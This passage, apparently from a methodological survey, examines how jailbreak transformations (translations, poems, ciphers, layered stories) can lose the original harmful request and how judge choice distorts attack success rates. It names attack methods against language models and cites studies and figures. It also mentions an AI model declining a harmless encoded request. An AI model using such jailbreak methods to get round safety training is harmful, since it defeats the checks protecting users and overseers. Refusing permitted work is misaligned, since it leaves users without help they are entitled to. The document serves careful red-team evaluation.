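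Frias's sets had only ten pairs per condition, one annotator, and short instructions written by a single model. They show that the failure happens in software people use, but not how common it is.

### Trained translation scores

COMET is a model trained to predict the scores that people give to translations. Its standard version takes the original sentence, the translation and a reference translation as input. A related model, CometKiwi, works without a reference, which is convenient because a new transformed prompt rarely has one. XCOMET is designed to find individual errors as well as score the whole translation.

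There is no agreed score above which a translated prompt counts as the same request. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) computed all three scores and LaBSE for MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. It used them to look for correlations with the models' behaviour rather than to approve or reject prompts.

These scores should work better than word counting because the models that produce them learned from human ratings. But the raters judged translation quality in general. A long, fluent translation may therefore score well even if one wrong verb changes what the user wants, and a clumsy one may lose points even if it keeps the request intact. The method also works only for translations, so a tester can't use it on a prompt rewritten as an English poem or a cipher.

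### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Anna baked a three-layer cake" entails "Anna baked a cake", but not the other way round. Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts and predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other.

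*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) gives this rule for comparing two answers to a question. Without the question, the rule for two texts a and b is

$$\mathrm{same}(a,b) = \mathbf{1}\left[\,a \models b \ \text{ and } \ b \models a\,\right]$$

where ⊨ means "entails", and the result is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Like the definition of request preservation, the rule tests both directions, so a vague rewrite fails: the seed entails it, but it doesn't entail the seed.

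This entailment rule is hard to apply to prompts because a request such as "Give me the steps" is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it entails nothing. The tester can first restate each prompt as a statement, such as "The user wants the steps to bake a three-layer cake". This is easy for a plain question, but restating a poem requires deciding what it asks for, which is what the check is supposed to determine.

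The basic rule needs no numerical threshold because it uses the label to which the model gives the highest probability. Wullschleger and colleagues use a graded version that multiplies the probabilities of entailment in the two directions and takes the square root. If the seed entails the rewrite with probability 0.95 and the rewrite entails the seed with probability 0.20, the score is 0.44, compared with an ordinary average of 0.58. A low probability in either direction lowers the score, as it should, but the tester has to choose a pass mark.

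Entailment can detect changes that cosine similarity misses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system with two modes for rewriting texts to make them less emotionally charged. The average cosine similarity with the original was nearly the same in both modes, at 0.846 and 0.827. But an NLI model found entailment in 95.1% of pairs in the first mode and only 27.8% in the second, because the second mode added supplementary text. In a safety test, a strict entailment check may therefore also reject a rewrite that adds a story around an unchanged request.

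NLI models also don't reliably detect reversals. When Frias used one in place of the cosine, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions, but 53% of the time on a separately written set, which is about the same as guessing. Wullschleger and colleagues found that near misses barely affected one of their two NLI models, while the other became less accurate on definitions of one to three sentences, and many prompts are at least that long.

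### How two automatic checks compared with people

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, tested an entailment check and a cosine threshold against human labels. D-Judge defends against attackers who use a judge model to score each response and improve their prompts step by step. It rewrites the responses so that the attacker's judge misjudges the progress, and an entailment check is meant to preserve their content.

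The validation used 100 rewritten responses, half meant to look more harmful to a judge and half meant to look less harmful. Annotators saw the prompt, the original response and the rewritten one, and said whether the two responses gave the same amount of actionable information. Gong and colleagues compared these labels with two-way entailment and with a rule that accepted any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

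| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 73.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Cosine above 0.8 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 70.7% | 78.5% |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 responses on which the check matched the human label. Precision is the share of rewrites accepted by the check that people also accepted, and recall is the share of human-accepted rewrites that the check also accepted. F1 combines precision and recall in one number.

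Gong and colleagues' conclusion that entailment is the more reliable signal is hard to accept, because its accuracy differs from cosine's by only two responses out of 100, which could easily be chance. The reported percentages imply that people approved 75 of the 100 rewrites and that each check approved 60. People agreed with 54 of entailment's approvals and 53 of cosine's. Entailment correctly rejected 19 bad rewrites, and cosine 18.

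Entailment passed 6 of the 25 bad rewrites and cosine passed 7, but each check also rejected more than 20 of the 75 good ones. Both were therefore right less often than a program that approved everything, which would have been right 75 times but useless, since it would have passed every bad rewrite. Rejecting good rewrites matters in a safety test because the discarded items may be the ones with the most unusual wording, which is what the test is about.

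False approvals are more serious because D-Judge tries again, up to five times, when a rewrite fails the check. Entailment passed 6 of the 25 bad rewrites (24%). If a rewriting model produced only bad versions of some text, and the check's errors were independent, one would pass within five attempts about 75% of the time.

Both checks were tested on responses, not prompts. Responses consist mostly of statements, which suits an entailment model. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the original response mentions that some people infringe copyright in certain ways, and the rewrite tells the reader to do it. The entailment check passed the pair, perhaps correctly, since the two contain the same information. In a prompt, however, changing a description of an act into a request for help with it can change what the prompt asks for. There is no strong reason to expect either check to do better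 on prompts than it did on responses.

### Asking a language model

A general-purpose language model can judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing and return yes or no, a score, or a probability. This method needs no restated prompts and can compare a seed prompt with a translation or a poem. Zhou and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single question about each pair.

The answer depends on the model and on how the tester asks. Wullschleger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's errors were both low and stable when it wrote out a probability, but not when they calculated the probability from how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no". Models also struggle with difficult prompts, which matter most. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which collected human descriptions of what users wanted, reports that asking a model to state the intent of these prompts doesn't reliably recover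 the user's goal.

Another problem arises when the model that checks the prompts also scores the tested models' answers. Suppose this model tends to read too much into vague text. Given the cake request and a poem about golden layers, it classifies the poem as a request for the recipe. The tested model replies with a few lines about flour and patience, and the rating model, comparing this reply with the original request, counts it as a recipe. The same tendency has caused the item to be counted as valid and the attack as successful, so the check on the prompt gives no protection against the scoring error.

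If two raters each misjudge 10% of prompt pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of the pairs. If the same misreading causes both raters' errors, both will be wrong on up to 10%.

Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to rate whether the transformed prompts preserved meaning and to label the responses, and they acknowledge the circularity. Its response labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 185 responses and with GPT-4o's on 250. These comparisons support its response labels but don't check its preservation ratings.

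A model can also end up rating its own writing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o both to paraphrase benchmark questions and to judge the results, though it also used human annotators. Its questions have known correct answers, so it could define a faithful rewrite as one that leaves the correct answer unchanged and keeps the information needed to reach it. Safety testers can't use this definition because harmful requests have no answer key.

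Using a model from another company to rate the pairs reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar text may misread the same poem in the same way. Researchers still have to compare a sample of the model's ratings with human ratings.

### Asking people

Researchers measure every other check against human ratings, so it matters how those ratings are collected. Morris and colleagues asked raters only whether the changes to a text preserved its original meaning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, asked raters separately whether each of 360 rewritten benchmark prompts kept its overall meaning and whether it kept the information needed to do the task. They counted a prompt as preserved only if both answers were yes. The second question would catch a rewritten cake prompt that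 leaves out the number of layers.

Raters should not know anything that could sway them, such as which model wrote a rewrite or whether it led to an unsafe answer. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test set in which language models rewrite forum posts about self-harm as prompts, reviewers compared each rewrite with its source without knowing which model had written it. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to paraphrase factual questions, annotators saw only the original question and the paraphrase.

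Reading the seed first can sway a rater. Someone who has just read a request for a cake recipe will find that request in a poem more easily than someone who hasn't. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* saw only the prompt and wrote one sentence on what the user wanted. A safety tester could do the same with transformed prompts and then have another person compare those sentences with the seeds. This takes longer, but it shows whether someone who hasn't seen the seed can find the request in the transformed prompt.

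The rater also needs the right knowledge. A rater checking a translation needs to read both languages well, since one who relies on a back-translation can be misled by its errors. Zhang and colleagues used native speakers, who found that some perfectly translated prompts still seemed less threatening in their own culture. A rater checking a technical request needs to know which details matter. For example, a baker knows that leaving out the oven temperature spoils a recipe, but other people may not.

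If raters are careful and the question is clear, two of them should usually agree. But raw agreement can mislead when most pairs are fine. Suppose that two raters each approve 90 of 100 pairs at random, without reading them. They will both approve about 81 and both reject about 1, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the raters do read the pairs, and both approve 86 of 100 and both reject 6, they agree on 92%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

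The correction changes how some published validations look. *VEILED-SH* reports that 10.1% of rewrites that had passed automated checks failed to preserve the severity of the original. Two of the study's authors reviewed 270 prompts between them, including 90 that both read. On those 90, their kappa for severity failures was only 0.315. The reviewers found errors that the automated checks had missed, but they often disagreed about which rewrites had them. Kappa was 0 for another fault, which they found in about 1% of rewrites. With so few cases, one or two disagreements can determine kappa, so a low value is weak evidence about how reliable the reviewers were.

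*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) reports that one annotator marked 95% of paraphrases as preserving the original intent, the other marked 91%, and at least one of them approved 98.5%. These figures imply that they agreed on 89% of pairs. They would agree on about 87% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16. Out of every 200 pairs, the first annotator rejected 10 and the second rejected 18, but only 3 pairs were rejected by both. The high approval rates suggest that most of the paraphrases were fine, but with so little overlap in the rejections, a tester can't be sure which ones to remove.

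Studies handle disagreements between annotators in different ways. *Hallucination-R1* takes a majority vote among at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues let a third team member decide, and *VEILED-SH* counts a failure if either reviewer reports one. The choice can matter more than any of the scores above. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, 1.5% of the paraphrases count as invalid if both annotators must reject them, and 12.5% if one rejection is enough.

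## How lost meaning changes the measured score

If a fifth of a test's transformed prompts no longer contain the request in their seeds, the published attack success rate could be too high, too low or about right. The error depends on how often the judge marks responses to those prompts as unsafe.

### The arithmetic of drift

Let v be the share of transformed prompts that are valid items, and a the rate at which the judge marks responses to them as unsafe. The remaining prompts have drifted, and f is the rate at which the judge marks responses to those as unsafe. The observed attack success rate, r, is a weighted average of the two rates:

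$$r = v\,a + (1-v)\,f$$

For example, suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 transformed prompts, of which 800 are valid, and the judge marks 80 of the responses to the valid prompts (10%) as unsafe. If the judge marks none of the responses to the other 200 as unsafe, the observed unsafe rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. If it marks half of them as unsafe, the total rises to 180 and the observed rate is 18%. The model's responses to the valid prompts are the same in both cases, but the model looks slightly safer than it is in the first case and much less safe than it is in the second.

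Subtracting a from both sides gives the size of the error:

$$r - a = (1-v)(f-a)$$

Drift lowers the measured score if the score on drifted prompts (f) is below the score on prompts that kept their meaning (a), and raises it if f is above a. Models that refuse most harmful requests have a low a, so drift can raise their measured score much more than it can lower it. If a is 2% and a tenth of the prompts have drifted, the measured score is 1.8% when f is 0% and 6.8% when f is 50%.

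A reader of a published score knows r and wants a:

$$a = \frac{r-(1-v)\,f}{v}$$

If f is unknown, setting it first to 1 and then to 0 gives the lowest and highest possible values:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r-(1-v)}{v}\right) \le a \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{r}{v}\right)$$

If 80% of the items are valid (v = 80%), an observed rate of 18% is compatible with any rate from 0% to 22.5% on those items. Unless the range is cut off at 0% or 100%, it is (1 − v)/v wide, which is 25 points when v is 80% and about 5 points when v is 95%. Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't narrow the range.

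Even a little drift in meaning can matter when the gap between the unsafe-response rates for seed and transformed prompts is small. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open-weight models. On average, the judge marked 11.08% of responses to the seeds and 18.65% of responses to the transformed prompts as unsafe, a gap of 7.57 points.

The group discards invalid or incomplete transformations, but suppose 10% of the prompts it used had drifted anyway (f = 0.1). The rate on valid items could then be anywhere from 9.6% to 20.7%. The lower end is unlikely, since it requires the judge to mark every response to a drifted prompt as unsafe. But it is below the rate on the plain seeds, so without some knowledge of f, nobody could tell from the averages whether the attacks had worked at all.

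Testers who have checked every pair don't need the bounds, because they can drop the drifted prompts and calculate *a* directly. They should also drop the matching seeds from the plain round so that both rates cover the same requests.

### What the judge reads and what it looks for

The value of f depends on the judge as well as the prompts. Suppose a rewrite has turned a harmful request into a harmless one, and the model answers it helpfully. A judge that checks only for refusals will count this as a successful attack, but one that checks for harmful content will not. The table shows the likely value of f for three kinds of drift.

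| What the drifted prompt asks for | Judge looks for a missing refusal | Judge looks for any harmful content | Judge looks for a harmful answer to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| A vaguer version of the request | High | Low | Low |
| Something else that is harmful | As often as the model complies | As often as the model complies | Near 0% |

The judge may also receive the seed, the transformed prompt or neither, and this choice can change the score greatly. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *SoK*, using saved responses from the model Qwen3-8B to ABJAttack, a jailbreak in which an assistant model rewrites each request. Their judge was HarmBench's classifier, which receives a description of a harmful behaviour and labels whether a response is an example of it.

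When the description was the full transformed prompt, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on which of four assistant models rewrote the prompt. When the description was the seed, it marked 3% to 18% of the same responses. GPT-BIN, a third judge that read only the response, marked 27% to 61%.

Hong and colleagues suggest that either version of the HarmBench check could mislead. The attack's language may influence the verdict if the judge is given the transformed prompt, while a judge given the seed may miss a harmful answer to a request that the rewriting has changed. Between 25% and 46% of the responses were harmful according to GPT-BIN but not according to HarmBench with the seed. Some of these may be harmful answers to a different question, and others may be mistakes by either judge. The study has no human labels, so there is no way to tell which are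 which.

The seed is the right reference for testing whether the model answered the original request, but a low score from a judge that uses it doesn't mean the responses were harmless.

### Translated requests that scored 96% or 3%

Early jailbreak studies often used the loosest kind of judge, a program that searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that such judges had inflated many published scores. They tried to reproduce an earlier study's reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for harmful questions translated into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

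Their replacement, StrongREJECT, gives a judge model the seed and the response. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With ρ = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s for specificity and c for convincingness, the score is

$$z = (1-\rho)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to a refusal or an answer with the lowest rating on both scales, and a score of 1 to an answer rated 5 on both. To check the method, five people rated 1,361 responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored responses an average of 0.484 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, scored them 0.012 higher.

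Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change the score of a single attack. They tested eight attacks with 50 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful requests. In the translation attack, they translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translated the model's replies back into English. They judged the replies in three ways: with a search for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and with the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. They counted a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a success, so its two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

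| Successes with translated requests | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 144 of 150 |
| Trained classifier | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 94 of 150 |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 150 |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two procedures and the least successful according to the third. The researchers then read the 50 final responses from Vicuna-7B that an automatic scorer had selected, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If these were the responses that the classifier rated, then at least 21 of the 40 it counted as successes only translated the request.

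Vicuna probably mistook the task in these 31 replies, since a model can translate a request back only if the foreign version still contains it, at least roughly. The replies are therefore not a count of drifted prompts, but they affect the score in the same way as drift. Vicuna never answered the requests, and a judge that looks for refusals counted the replies as successes.

StrongREJECT avoids this error by instructing the judge to count a response as a refusal if nothing in it is relevant to the seed. As a result, an answer to a drifted prompt will usually score 0, even if the model complied fully with the prompt.

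The three procedures don't form a simple scale from lenient to strict, so a reader can't correct for a lenient judge by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside a layered story, succeeded 56 times out of 150 under the StrongREJECT criteria, but the classifier counted no successes. Prompts that use persuasion techniques had 79 successes under the StrongREJECT criteria, the most of any attack, but 10 according to the classifier.

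The study's limits make its individual rates unreliable. All three models are small, and two date from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check Qwen3-30B's judgments against human labels, and they used that model to build two of the attacks. They ran the experiment once and didn't fully specify which candidate responses each procedure received. Translation also had four chances per request, because the phrase search counted a success if the reply to any of the four translations contained no refusal phrase. The 2.7% is therefore weak evidence about how well translation works against current models, but the difference between 144 and 4 is too large to be due to chance.

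### Whether a harmful answer proves that the request survived

A harmful answer to the seed request is evidence that the transformed prompt conveyed that request, so using a strict judge seems to remove the need to check the prompts.

This is mostly right for the successes. A judge that counts only harmful answers to the seed brings f close to 0, so r is close to v × a and can't be much higher than a. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the measured rate would be 8% with the strict judge, and the rate on valid items is at least that high. A tester who only wants to show that a model is vulnerable can therefore rely on such a judge and skip the check for request preservation.

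Exceptions can occur when a model fills in a vague prompt on its own or repeats information that the rewriting added. If a poem about a cake mentions the oven temperature, an answer that repeats it will look more specific than it is, and a judge that hasn't read the poem can't tell that the temperature came from it.

Real judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges that all score the response against the seed. Five of them used the same underlying model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B without safety training. One of the two English test sets contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. On these, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 93.0% of the time, and JADES, which splits the seed into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched them 95.2% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge matched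 them 85.5% of the time, but about 35% of the responses it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

The argument does not apply to responses that the judge marks as safe. In the example, the strict judge marks 920 of 1,000 responses as safe, but 200 of those are responses to prompts that did not contain the request. They still count in the denominator, as if the model had been tested and had passed. If half the prompts had lost their original meaning and the model gave unsafe responses to 40% of the rest, the unsafe response rate measured with the strict judge would be 20%, half the true rate.

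With a strict judge, lost meaning does not change the ranking of models that receive the same transformed prompts. The share of valid prompts, v, is the same for all of them, so every model's score falls in the same proportion. The ranking of rewriting styles can change, because v differs between them. Suppose 95% of paraphrases are valid and those get unsafe answers 20% of the time, while 60% of poems are valid and those get unsafe answers 30% of the time. The strict judge's scores are then 19% for paraphrases and 18% for poems, even though poems weaken the model's refusals more.

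Lost meaning also distorts the comparison with the seeds. If a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of the seeds and to 11% of the valid transformed prompts, the wording makes no difference. But if 30% of the transformed prompts have lost their original meaning, the rate measured by a strict judge falls to 7.7%, and the model seems safer under attack. Maple and colleagues found lower rates on transformed prompts than on seeds for Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the transformed prompts or have recognized them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread disguised responses. Transformed prompts that no longer contain the original request would produce the same pattern.

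A model's failure to understand a rewritten request would also lower its measured rate of harmful answers. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to an average of 24.8% across 16 attacks. In some cases, it had answered the plain request but could not work out the rewritten one.

One way to find out how many requests get lost is to rewrite harmless questions with known answers in the same way. Souly and colleagues used 37 jailbreak methods to rewrite 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. The methods that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the lowest scores. They concluded that jailbreaks make models less capable, but GPT-4o would also do worse if the rewriting had removed information from the questions, and we can't tell from the scores which happened. The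 total drop in score from both causes is still useful for estimating how many requests got through, provided that harmless questions survive the rewriting about as well as harmful ones.

### When two success rates can be compared

Drift is one of several reasons two attack success rates may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a defined population of requests, a definition of success and a set of conditions. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if there is both *conceptual coherence*, meaning it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, and *measurement validity*, meaning the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately.

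A medical trial illustrates the first condition. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the result would be meaningless even with millions of patients and no errors in the data.

Making a transformed safety test coherent starts with deciding what it is for. Under the definitions Chouldechova and colleagues use, a jailbreak is any transformation of the seed, and the judge decides whether the response succeeds with respect to the seed, so a rewrite that loses the request counts as a failed attack. If the test is meant to measure how often a person using this method will get what they want, drifted prompts belong in the denominator and r from a strict judge is the right number. Drifted prompts don't belong in a test of whether the model's refusals depend on wording, for which the right number is a. The Resilience Gap, MLCommons'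 name for the difference between the two rounds, measures this dependence on wording only when r and a are close.

Both rounds of testing also need the same number of attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 13B Chat scored 89% and another scored 31%. But the first attack succeeded on a request if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second got only one response per request. To measure the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study that used a different judge had found 31% for the same model and requests, with one response per request.

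Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times. By the StrongREJECT criteria, half the requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with none when each was sent once. A tester who sends five rewrites of each request should therefore also send the original five times.

Measurement validity depends largely on the judge. Let α be the true share of unsafe responses, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the judge correctly marks as unsafe, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. On average, the observed rate is

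$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

The formula for judge error has the same form as the drift formula, with safe responses in place of drifted prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both respond unsafely half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge correctly flags more of the second model's unsafe responses but also wrongly flags more of its safe ones. The measured unsafe rate is therefore 46% for the first model and 60% for the second.

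The judge's errors can also create a gap between a plain round and a transformed one. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe in each round, and the judge catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses to plain prompts, but 12% of the safe responses to poems, because some of those responses are poems themselves and harder to interpret. The observed unsafe rates are then 10.8% and 19.8%, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Using the same judge in both rounds doesn't prevent this, since it can be less accurate on one kind of response than on the other.

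Maple and colleagues measured their judge's errors on 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreak prompts. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These figures can't be used in the formula to correct the published rates. A judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses from any model, even a perfectly safe one, but the observed average was 18.65%. The judge's false alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, by an unknown amount.

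A valid measurement also requires harmful seeds, because even a perfect rewrite of a harmless seed can't show whether wording weakens refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from a widely cited jailbreak study and found that only one was clearly a request for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

### How selection changes what the test measures

When a test tries several versions of each seed and counts a success if any of them works, it favours drifted versions, especially if the judge is lenient. In the example where f is 50%, only 20% of the prompts have drifted, but they account for 100 of the 180 responses that the judge marks as unsafe (56%). If someone collects the "successful" prompts from this test, most of them will have lost the request.

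Selection also increases the error in the score. Suppose the tester writes five versions of each seed, all seeds are equally easy, and the versions succeed independently. If every version were valid, 41% of the seeds would get at least one unsafe response. With 20% drift and the lenient judge, the measured score is 63%. That is an error of 22 points, compared with 8 points when each seed has one version. A strict judge prevents drifted prompts from being selected, but the score is then 34%, because on average one of the five attempts is wasted on a drifted version.

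Ordinary mistakes by the judge accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful will report a success for about 39.5% of requests if each request gets 50 attempts and the mistakes are independent.

Testers can also select attack settings instead of individual prompts. Maple and colleagues tried each attack in various configurations on about 15 development prompts and kept the ones with the highest success rates against Gemma 2 9B Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. They then applied those settings to different seeds, so they could not keep individual prompts that had succeeded by chance. But if a setting succeeds because it softens requests, it will soften the new ones too. Both people and judge models rated the development responses, which should have caught the more obvious cases of softening.

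Discarding prompts whose meaning has drifted also skews the score, because some kinds of request are harder to rewrite and lose more prompts. Suppose a test has 500 privacy prompts and 500 violent-crime prompts, and a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of the first and 4% of the second, or 12% overall. If reviewers discard 10% of the privacy prompts and half of the violent-crime prompts, 450 and 250 remain. The overall rate rises to 100 out of 700, or 14.3%, although the model's rate for each kind of prompt is unchanged.

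The tester can correct this by calculating the rate for each hazard category and weighting the categories by their original sizes, which gives 12% again. Weighting doesn't help if the surviving prompts differ from the discarded ones within a category. Short, simple requests are probably easier to rewrite faithfully than long ones with many conditions, and models may refuse the two kinds at different rates. Comparing the model's responses to the seeds of the kept and discarded prompts would show whether the two groups differed before rewriting.

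When a transformation fails, Maple and colleagues replace it with a prompt from another attack of the same general type. This keeps the test the same size but changes the mix of attacks. An attack that often garbles the request contributes fewer prompts, and those probably come from the seeds that were easiest to rewrite. Its score may therefore look better than it would on the full set.

To select the seeds, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models, kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two, and ranked them by how many models responded safely. From the top 75 in each hazard category, two reviewers chose 24, favouring short, direct prompts that would suit many kinds of rewriting. This selection probably reduces drift, but it also means that the 7.57-point gap was measured on requests that are easy to rewrite and that most models refuse when asked plainly.

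## Ciphers and whether the model can read them

A cipher, or any other encoding, replaces the characters of a text by a fixed rule. If the rule is reversible, a program can undo it and compare the result with the seed prompt character by character. For an encoding T and a seed x,

$$T^{-1}(T(x)) = x$$

A reversible encoding guarantees that the original request can be recovered, which a poem or paraphrase does not. Nobody has to judge whether the request survived the encoding, but it remains an open question whether the model can understand the encoded text.

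The guarantee covers only the encoded text. Testers usually add an instruction to decode that text and respond, and a model may react to this instruction rather than to the encoded request.

### Four outcomes in one score

| Outcome | What the tester sees | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded and answered | A harmful answer to the seed | Unsafe |
| Decoded and refused | A refusal | Safe |
| Not decoded | A guess, an answer to some other question, or a request to clarify | Safe |
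| Refused because the input is encoded | A refusal or an empty reply, which a harmless message would also have received | Safe |

The attack success rate counts the top row and merges the other three. Of those three, only "decoded and refused" is evidence that the model's safety training works on encoded text. Even a strict judge such as StrongREJECT counts a failure to decode as a safe response.

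*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) separated failures to understand from safe responses. The study sent 300 harmful seeds to five small models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The models gave harmful answers to 22.9% of the plain seeds, but to only 0.13% of the same seeds in Base64, a standard computer encoding. The judge classed 65.6% of the responses to encoded prompts as comprehension failures, although by the usual measure the encoding made the models much safer. Mistral 7B, for example, answered one encoded hacking request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Of the 343 cases in which a model had answered the plain seed harmfully, 299 became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses.

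The 65.6% may be too high, since the judge chose "comprehension failure" more often than a human annotator did. Maddula also counts every brief refusal as safe, so the results can't show whether the model had read the request it refused.

Those are easier to tell apart when a model can reply in code. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) put examples of a letter-substitution code in the prompt and then sent harmful requests in that code. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of them, refused 26% in the code and refused 70% in plain English. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 79% in the code and 6% in English. Li and colleagues interpret GPT-5.3 Instant's English refusals as a refusal to take part in the coded exchange at all. That is plausible, but the model could also have decoded the requests, recognized the harm and refused in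 English.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages, which Li and colleagues attribute to the provider's filters. Their prompts included some harmful examples, so the encoding may not have been the only trigger. But encoding alone can be enough to stop Claude from answering. The programming blog Invent with Python (2026) used a simple letter-shift cipher to encode a user's harmless request to be called Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 decoded it and agreed, while Claude gave no answer. The post quotes guidance that encoded text can set off Sonnet 4.5's safety filters.

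### Correcting for what a model can read

A model can look safer than another because it decodes fewer of the test prompts. Suppose two models each receive 100 encoded harmful prompts. Model A decodes 90 and answers 9 unsafely. Model B decodes 20 and answers 4 unsafely. B has the lower attack success rate, 4% compared with 9%, because it decoded fewer prompts. Among the prompts each model decoded, B gave unsafe answers to 20% and A to 10%.

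The correction divides the attack success rate by the share of prompts decoded, so it is accurate only if all unsafe answers come from decoded prompts. A model may also answer some undecoded prompts unsafely, perhaps by guessing from a few words it recognized. The tester has to subtract those answers first, as with answers to drifted prompts. If both models answer just 2.5% of undecoded prompts unsafely, the corrected rates are 9.7% for A and 10% for B, and the difference almost disappears.

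The correction also assumes that the model decodes as well during the attack as in the decoding test. If B decodes 40 prompts during the attack, its rate is 10%, not 20%. The two rates also cover different prompts, since B probably decodes only the shortest and simplest ones. Comparing A and B only on prompts that both decoded would fix this, but there are at most 20 of those and possibly only 10. Even with all 20, B's 4 unsafe answers are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

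The 4% figure measures how often this attack works on B today. The 20% figure indicates the risk if a later version of B can read the cipher better but is no better at refusing.

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early cipher test called CipherChat. People judged a response valid if it was natural and relevant to the query, but the main unsafe rates were calculated over all responses, valid or not.

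### Decoding tests and harmless questions

The simplest control is to ask the model for the decoded text and compare it with the seed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes a letter-shift cipher because none of the tested models could decode it, and excludes Llama-3.1-8B from a Base64 test because it could not decode Base64. If these cases had been included, their low scores would have looked like resistance to the attack.

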